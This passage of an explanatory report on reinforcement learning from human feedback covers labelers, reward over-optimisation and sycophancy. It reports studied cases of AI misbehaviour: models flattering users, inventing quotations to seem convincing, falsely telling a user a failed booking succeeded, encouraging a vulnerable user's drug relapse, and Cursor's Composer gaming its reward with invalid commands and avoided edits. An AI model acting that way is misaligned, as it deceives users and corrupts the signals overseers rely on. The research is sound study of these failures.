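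InstructGPT provides the best direct comparison between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, because both models started from GPT-3 and the same group of labelers supplied the data. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. On TruthfulQA, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% of the SFT model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. In the WebGPT experiments, people preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the model that only imitated demonstrations 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time.

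As with the summarisers of 2020, these gains do not show that paying for comparisons improves a model more than paying for written answers. InstructGPT used rankings for 33,207 prompts to train its reward model, in addition to the 12,725 written answers available for SFT. Neither OpenAI nor Meta tried spending the whole labeling budget on written answers.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued for training on examples, using a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta and only 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from internet forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250 to have a consistent style. They proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", the view that training after pretraining teaches a model little beyond style.

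People compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so LIMA won less often than that. It lost most of its comparisons with Claude and GPT-4, the two strongest RLHF products in the group.

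Only the comparison with DaVinci003 seems to count against RLHF, but OpenAI had built that model on a different pretrained model, so LIMA's advantage could come from its pretraining. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LIMA, which would have shown what training on preference comparisons could add. They have better evidence for the narrower claim that the quality of fine-tuning examples matters more than their number. The same pretrained model did worse than LIMA when fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that another group had generated automatically. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind brought little improvement.

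LIMA's thousand training examples also left gaps that matter in a public product. Only 13 showed how to refuse a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Lambert's objection that success on chat tests need not extend to harder abilities also applies to LIMA, since its test prompts were largely everyday questions.

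Meta published Llama 2 two months after *LIMA*. Touvron and colleagues cited *LIMA* with approval for its finding that a few good examples beat many poor ones, but they also collected 1.4 million comparisons. The two positions are compatible. Bai and colleagues had wondered whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on some of those it already has. If it mostly does the latter, *LIMA* may be right that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and comparisons may still be better than a thousand examples at showing which of the model's possible answers people want.

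## The people who do the comparing

Few people made the comparisons behind the early chat models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Anthropic found at one stage that roughly 20 crowd workers had produced about 80% of its data. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, five of whom did about half the work. A reward model learns from the labelers' choices, so developers shaped their models by picking labelers and telling them what to look for.

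### Recruitment and pay

Ziegler and colleagues left recruitment to Scale AI. The company trained a few trusted workers and had them label a large number of samples. It turned the samples that several of them agreed on into test questions, mixed these in with the real questions it sent to freelancers, and dropped freelancers who did badly on the test questions. This catches careless people, but it would miss any habit the trusted workers shared, such as rewarding copied text or favouring replies that agree with the reader.

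OpenAI found InstructGPT's labelers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Ouyang and colleagues screened the candidates because some customers' prompts touched on sensitive subjects. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and these replies needed an average grade of about 6 out of 7. Finally, they said which topics and cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team with a broad range of knowledge.

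Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, where they invited experienced workers based in the US. They checked how well people wrote instead of testing their choices, because they guessed that people who hold interesting conversations are also good judges. They tried having workers review one another's choices, but those who took on difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so relying on the scores would have penalised some of the most useful conversations.

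Neither OpenAI paper gives a pay rate. Anthropic says only that it tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage. It paid Upwork workers by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers, who worked much faster, by the task. Fewer than half of InstructGPT's labelers answered an anonymous survey, and 17 of the 19 who did agreed that their pay was fair.

### Instructions

Labelers in InstructGPT's final evaluation had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, the reverse of the order in training, so the model was scored by a different standard from the one it had learned. They could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to pick the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

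Anthropic avoided ranking these aims by collecting helpfulness and harmfulness judgments in separate tasks. It told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them about invented web links. But it then trained one reward model on both sets of labels without marking which standard each label followed, so the model's scores reflected a tradeoff between helpfulness and harm that workers had not been asked to make.

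### How often people agree

Agreement rates depend on the number of options. Two people picking at random agree 25% of the time when choosing from four texts and 50% of the time when choosing from two. The number in brackets in the table adjusts for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Options | Two labelers | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
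| Happy stories, 2019 | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| WebGPT | 2 | 73% (0.46) | 74% (0.48) | – |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 2 | 73% (0.45) | – | – |
| InstructGPT, separate labelers | 2 | 77% (0.55) | – | – |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2 | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

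Agreement among labelers measures how consistent the data is, while their agreement with researchers measures whether they are applying the standard the developers had in mind. On the 2019 Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if many of them used the same shortcut. This is only suggestive, because the rate of agreement with researchers has a margin of error of 5 points.

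Agreement between researchers shows how hard the task is even for people who wrote the instructions. After adjusting for chance, agreement between researchers hardly changed from 2019 to 2020, while agreement between labelers rose a great deal. This fits the view that closer supervision had improved the labels.

Agreement also depends on the texts being compared. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labelers comparing two similar summaries, to about 85%, for the best labelers on easy pairs. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, so some disagreement comes from details that one person noticed and another missed.

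### What disagreement does to the reward model

Labelers' random mistakes shrink the gaps between reward scores. Suppose 90% of attentive labelers prefer one reply to another, a Bradley–Terry gap of 2.2. If a fifth of all labelers answer at random, only 82% choose that reply, and the gap falls to 1.5. The ranking stays the same, but the reward becomes weaker relative to the KL penalty.

Disagreement among labelers also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If two labelers agree on 73% of pairs, even the best possible reward model would match one labeler's choices only 73% to 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if labelers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. The 63% accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model is better than it looks if Meta's annotators disagreed about as often.

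Collecting more labels per pair reduces noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team usually collected one label per pair anyway, to cover more pairs. Discarding labels that the labelers were unsure about made the reward model worse, because even those labels contained some information.

### Whose preferences

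Averaging people's judgments helps with mistakes, but people also disagree because they want different things. Among the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. Anthropic drew its general pool from Mechanical Turk workers in the US. In its survey, 82% of that pool and 68% of its regular workers described themselves as white. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's public data, found that flaws in the data's quality and concept of harm can lead models to handle safety differently for different demographic groups.

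For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to find out how much it matters who compares the replies. Participants were paid £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models, often about their values or controversial subjects. They scored replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they liked best. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a reply good. Each of the 8,011 conversations is linked to a profile of the participant.

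The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the ranking included only people in the US, and Mistral 7B rose seven places when it included only people in Africa. Random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be noise. But people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the replies.

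Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 white Americans tended to suit the US sample as a whole better than one chosen by 100 representative Americans, but it suited non-white participants worse. The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the four-way choices in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so people shown its reply still preferred another more than half the time.

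### One score for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how such disagreements affect a reward model. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A comparison does not record how much is at stake for the person who makes it, so training on the users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.

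With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that can assign any scores provably ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose 55% of labelers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
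|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to both alternatives, but B has the highest average. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these choices puts B about 0.53 above A, which predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B. The winner can therefore depend on which other replies the developers sampled.

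The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 55% falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 45% and A wins.

B may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which protects the majority from a small group with very strong views. The objection is that developers apply the Borda count without having decided to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone if the data leaves out something that affected people's choices.

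### Modelling the disagreement

Their own remedy is a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores. In one version, the range has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when a labeler chooses reply *a* over reply *b* is:

$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Replies that people disagree about get a large σ. Developers can train on a low point in the range instead of the mean, which steers the policy away from replies that some people rate very badly or that score very badly by some standards.

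Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked whether the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the prompts. A version that assigned a probability to each of a fixed set of scores did so for 13% when replies were compared by the bottom 1% of their score distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. They did not train a chatbot against these rewards, so the test does not show whether the improvement would hold under reinforcement learning.

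If developers know which standard or person produced each label, they can model the differences directly. Meta did this for two standards, safety and helpfulness, by using a separate reward model for each. Other methods deal with differences between people. *Personalized Soups* (2023) trains models for different preferences and merges their parameters to suit a user. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns rewards for several groups and trains the policy to raise the score of the group it serves worst.

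Personalisation avoids imposing one group's taste on another, but it requires data about each user. People's preferences can also conflict with their own interests or with other people's. Kirk and colleagues note that some participants wanted chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm, and that some wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot while others wanted a neutral one. Developers still have to decide which requests to refuse for everyone.

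### From crowd workers to professionals

Reports of very low pay in this industry often concern work other than comparing a chatbot's replies. In January 2023, for example, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that OpenAI had hired, and their labels trained a filter to detect toxic text. Preference labelers can also encounter disturbing material. Anthropic, for instance, asked its workers to provoke offensive and harmful replies.

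By 2026 AI companies were paying many professionals to produce training data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains why. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Models improved faster at programming, where software can test the result. Companies therefore began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in fields with no such test.

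One of the main suppliers is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match engineers with technology companies. It reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025, has supplied both OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

The feature follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. An AI program interviewed her, and Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria for an unnamed client. She enjoyed the work and found it well paid, but the project stopped after two days and Mercor later cancelled it. Her next offer was to evaluate chatbot conversations, and the training session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. Most of the workers in the feature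 asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering lawyers $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found advertised rates of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A worker whose project ends after two days earns little at any of these rates. The rates cover coding, writing and robotics data as well as judging replies, so they don't show what a comparison now costs.

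Total spending is harder to establish. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's guide, cites a *Time* estimate that each major AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people.

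## Over-optimisation, sycophancy and feedback from users

A model trained with RLHF can earn high scores and still write bad answers. The reward model may predict labelers' preferences incorrectly, labelers may misjudge which answer is better, and users may give high ratings to answers simply because they find them pleasing. Collecting more comparisons helps when the reward model's predictions are wrong, but it only reinforces mistakes shared by the people comparing the answers.

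### Training past the peak

To test how far they could train a summariser against one reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different KL coefficients and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light training improved the summaries. As training went further, labelers liked them less and less, contrary to the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. One of these policies had reached a KL divergence of 250, far above the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for in their story models.

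Ibarz and colleagues had seen a similar decline in Atari games when they trained new policies against frozen reward models. Picking the best of many samples by ROUGE also led to a decline, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model.

### The cost of an imperfect reward model

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the policy's replies with the gold model. The gold model is correct by definition, so any gap between its scores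 and the proxy's is the proxy's error.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* replies from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to 0 for the initial policy, followed these formulas:

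$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. The slope of the best-of-*n* curve is then 1 − 0.5*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 2. That is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. Beyond that point, drawing more samples makes the chosen reply worse:

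| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Samples per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-*n* sampling from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The formula predicts three quarters of the possible gain with six samples and no gain with 24 million.

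In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak comes at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, because it changes the policy step by step instead of choosing among the original policy's replies. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised the proxy reward. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold score peaked slightly higher.

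Larger proxy reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their quality peaked at almost the same divergence as that of smaller policies.

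Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Replies with a proxy score 2 points above average will then have true scores that are, on average, 1 point above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but replies with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For quality to fall, the proxy must make larger or more systematic errors on the replies that optimisation favours.

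Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset.

### A taste for length

Reward models often overrate long answers. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Length explained about a third of the trained policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 example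 in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer but worse answers.

One defence is to correct for length in the training objective, though this removes only one of the features that the policy can exploit. In the experiments on DPO and its relatives, the correction changed how often GPT-4 preferred the answers at a given divergence from the reference model, but quality still peaked and then declined, perhaps even more sharply. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on length.

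### Sycophancy in the comparisons

A perfect copy of labelers' judgments would still contain their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for one such mistake, a preference for answers that agree with the user. The study first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

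"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model predicted the labellers' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful replies.

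The researchers also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception. For each, they produced a truthful reply and a sycophantic one, selecting the most persuasive sycophantic reply from 4,096 samples. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they erred because they were persuaded, rather than because they wanted their own beliefs confirmed.

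These errors matter when developers optimise against the reward model. Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic replies to the hardest misconceptions, then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies to each. About 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. A judge that always favoured the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Starting the reward model's input with a request for truthful answers reduced sycophancy somewhat.

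RLHF is not the only source of sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic at the start, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. In another test, choosing the best of up to 32 samples with the same reward model reduced two of the three forms measured.

Agreeing with the user is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. They tested three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's data, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

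| Comparisons | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when a user had a fact right. This weakens the simple claim that labelers teach models to flatter. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply, by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, which may explain some of this difference, but the two groups also saw different prompts and replies.

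### More convincing, but not more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would unintentionally produce persuasive falsehoods like those Sharma and colleagues had written deliberately. Wen's group used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

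They then asked people to judge the results. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but people believed them more:

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
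|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and sometimes included invented quotations and statistics. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

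In their 2026 paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so in more than 85% of cases the model did not receive enough of the story to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Under these conditions, the model could still learn to sound correct without being able to learn to answer correctly. They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with complete stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

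According to the critics, Wen's team defended the missing story as a realistic limit on what human judges know. The critics did not repeat the tests on people, the programming experiment or the version with the task-specific reward model, and they agree that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results are therefore good evidence that a model rewarded only for persuasion can fool people, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has enough information to recognise a correct answer.

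### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users often have a personal stake in a reply, unlike labelers, who work to instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' reactions more influence over ChatGPT in an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model, which it released over 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained of extravagant flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a person posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for them.

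OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributing the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that votes can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment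 that removed only the vote-based reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the votes caused.

The tests before release failed in a similar way to the training. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as expected, since it was trained partly on what users like. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

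OpenAI also reported that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A year and a half later, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This happened without any further training, so better reward data alone may not remove the problem from a personalised chatbot.

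### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if developers trained on users' votes (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They simulated users with a language model and repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the conversations that received the highest and lowest ratings.

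In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, users gave good ratings to replies that supported harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use, and the model learned to encourage those wishes. These behaviours appeared after a few rounds of training, although the model had already received safety training.

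The researchers then made most of the therapy users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the rest. A policy can answer differently depending on the prompt, so good ratings from the other 98% do little to correct how it treats the vulnerable 2%. The harm would barely affect an average over all users, like the one in a product trial.

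The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training improved these scores but hardly reduced the manipulation. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

The experiment is artificial in ways that favour the result. The prompt gave the vulnerable users traits that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, whereas a real product would have to infer this from conversation or memory. The simulated feedback was also more consistent than real votes. Williams and colleagues accept that this feedback doesn't represent typical users, but argue that a small minority voting this way would be enough to produce the effect.

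### Hearts at Meta

Some companies have deliberately trained on user signals and reported the results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can give replies from Meta's chatbot. Giving a heart is a deliberate judgment, much like the votes that the MIT chatbots collected in 2019, although Han, Chen and colleagues call it an implicit signal. About one in every 1,000 replies gets a heart, which is as rare as the MIT researchers would have predicted.

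Meta has enough users to make up for this. The team trained a model to predict the probability of a heart, using a million replies, 10% of which had hearts. At the usual rate, it takes about 100 million replies to collect those 100,000 hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

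The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a weighted combination of three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the model received 9.7% more hearts from users than a model trained without that reward, and with a weight of 0.3 it received 28% more. At a starting rate of one heart per 1,000 replies, a 28% increase would bring the rate to about 1.3 per 1,000.

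The most visible change was a bubblier tone. As the weight on hearts rose, the helpfulness score fell further, and both versions became somewhat less safe. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the heart predictor sometimes penalised correct refusals. People also tend to use hearts to end a conversation warmly, and when this reward had too much weight, the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The MIT chatbot that asked a question in every turn had exploited its reward in a similar way.

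Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them to a larger share of the chatbot's replies on their first day were more likely to be using it a week or two later. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This correlation does not establish that training a model to attract hearts makes people stay, let alone that it helps them, because happier users may both give more hearts and stay longer.

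### Code that users accept and keep

A programmer's reaction to suggested code is better evidence of whether it was useful. In the code editor Cursor, a feature called Tab predicts the user's next edit. The user presses a key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained Tab's model on these reactions in 2025, using the same kind of update as REINFORCE.

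In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect its data in about two hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher than before. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same number of requests, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

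Acceptance is still an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on acceptance rates for the Copilot assistant could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company also began optimising for how much accepted code stayed in the file.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company collects users' reactions to the current model, trains on them, tests the result and releases a new version, as often as every five hours. In a comparison test on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

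Cursor also found its model, Composer, exploiting the reward. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on difficult tasks to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The share of replies with edits dropped until the team noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch, since people who need working code will complain. This is more plausible for unfinished code than for flattery, because users who enjoy being flattered may not complain.

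### Implicit signals after 2019

These products show that ordinary use can supply enough feedback to improve a model, as early researchers had hoped. Meta's use of hearts is further evidence against the MIT group's claim that deliberate feedback can't scale.

Cursor also treats a dissatisfied message as a bad sign, much as the MIT researchers rewarded cheerful replies. But it can combine this signal with whether the user keeps the code, which is closer to eBay's use of search queries in 2018. A programmer has usually had some chance to see whether an edit works before keeping it, while a user who gives a heart to friendly advice may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

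Cursor also trains on live use, which the MIT researchers had avoided partly for safety. It relies on tests before each release to catch problems, but such tests can miss faults that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's tests did in April 2025.

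## Other ways to optimise for preferences

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their first chat models with PPO, and Meta used it in the last round of Llama 2. PPO takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune. From 2023, researchers published several simpler ways to train a model on the same comparisons.

### What PPO costs

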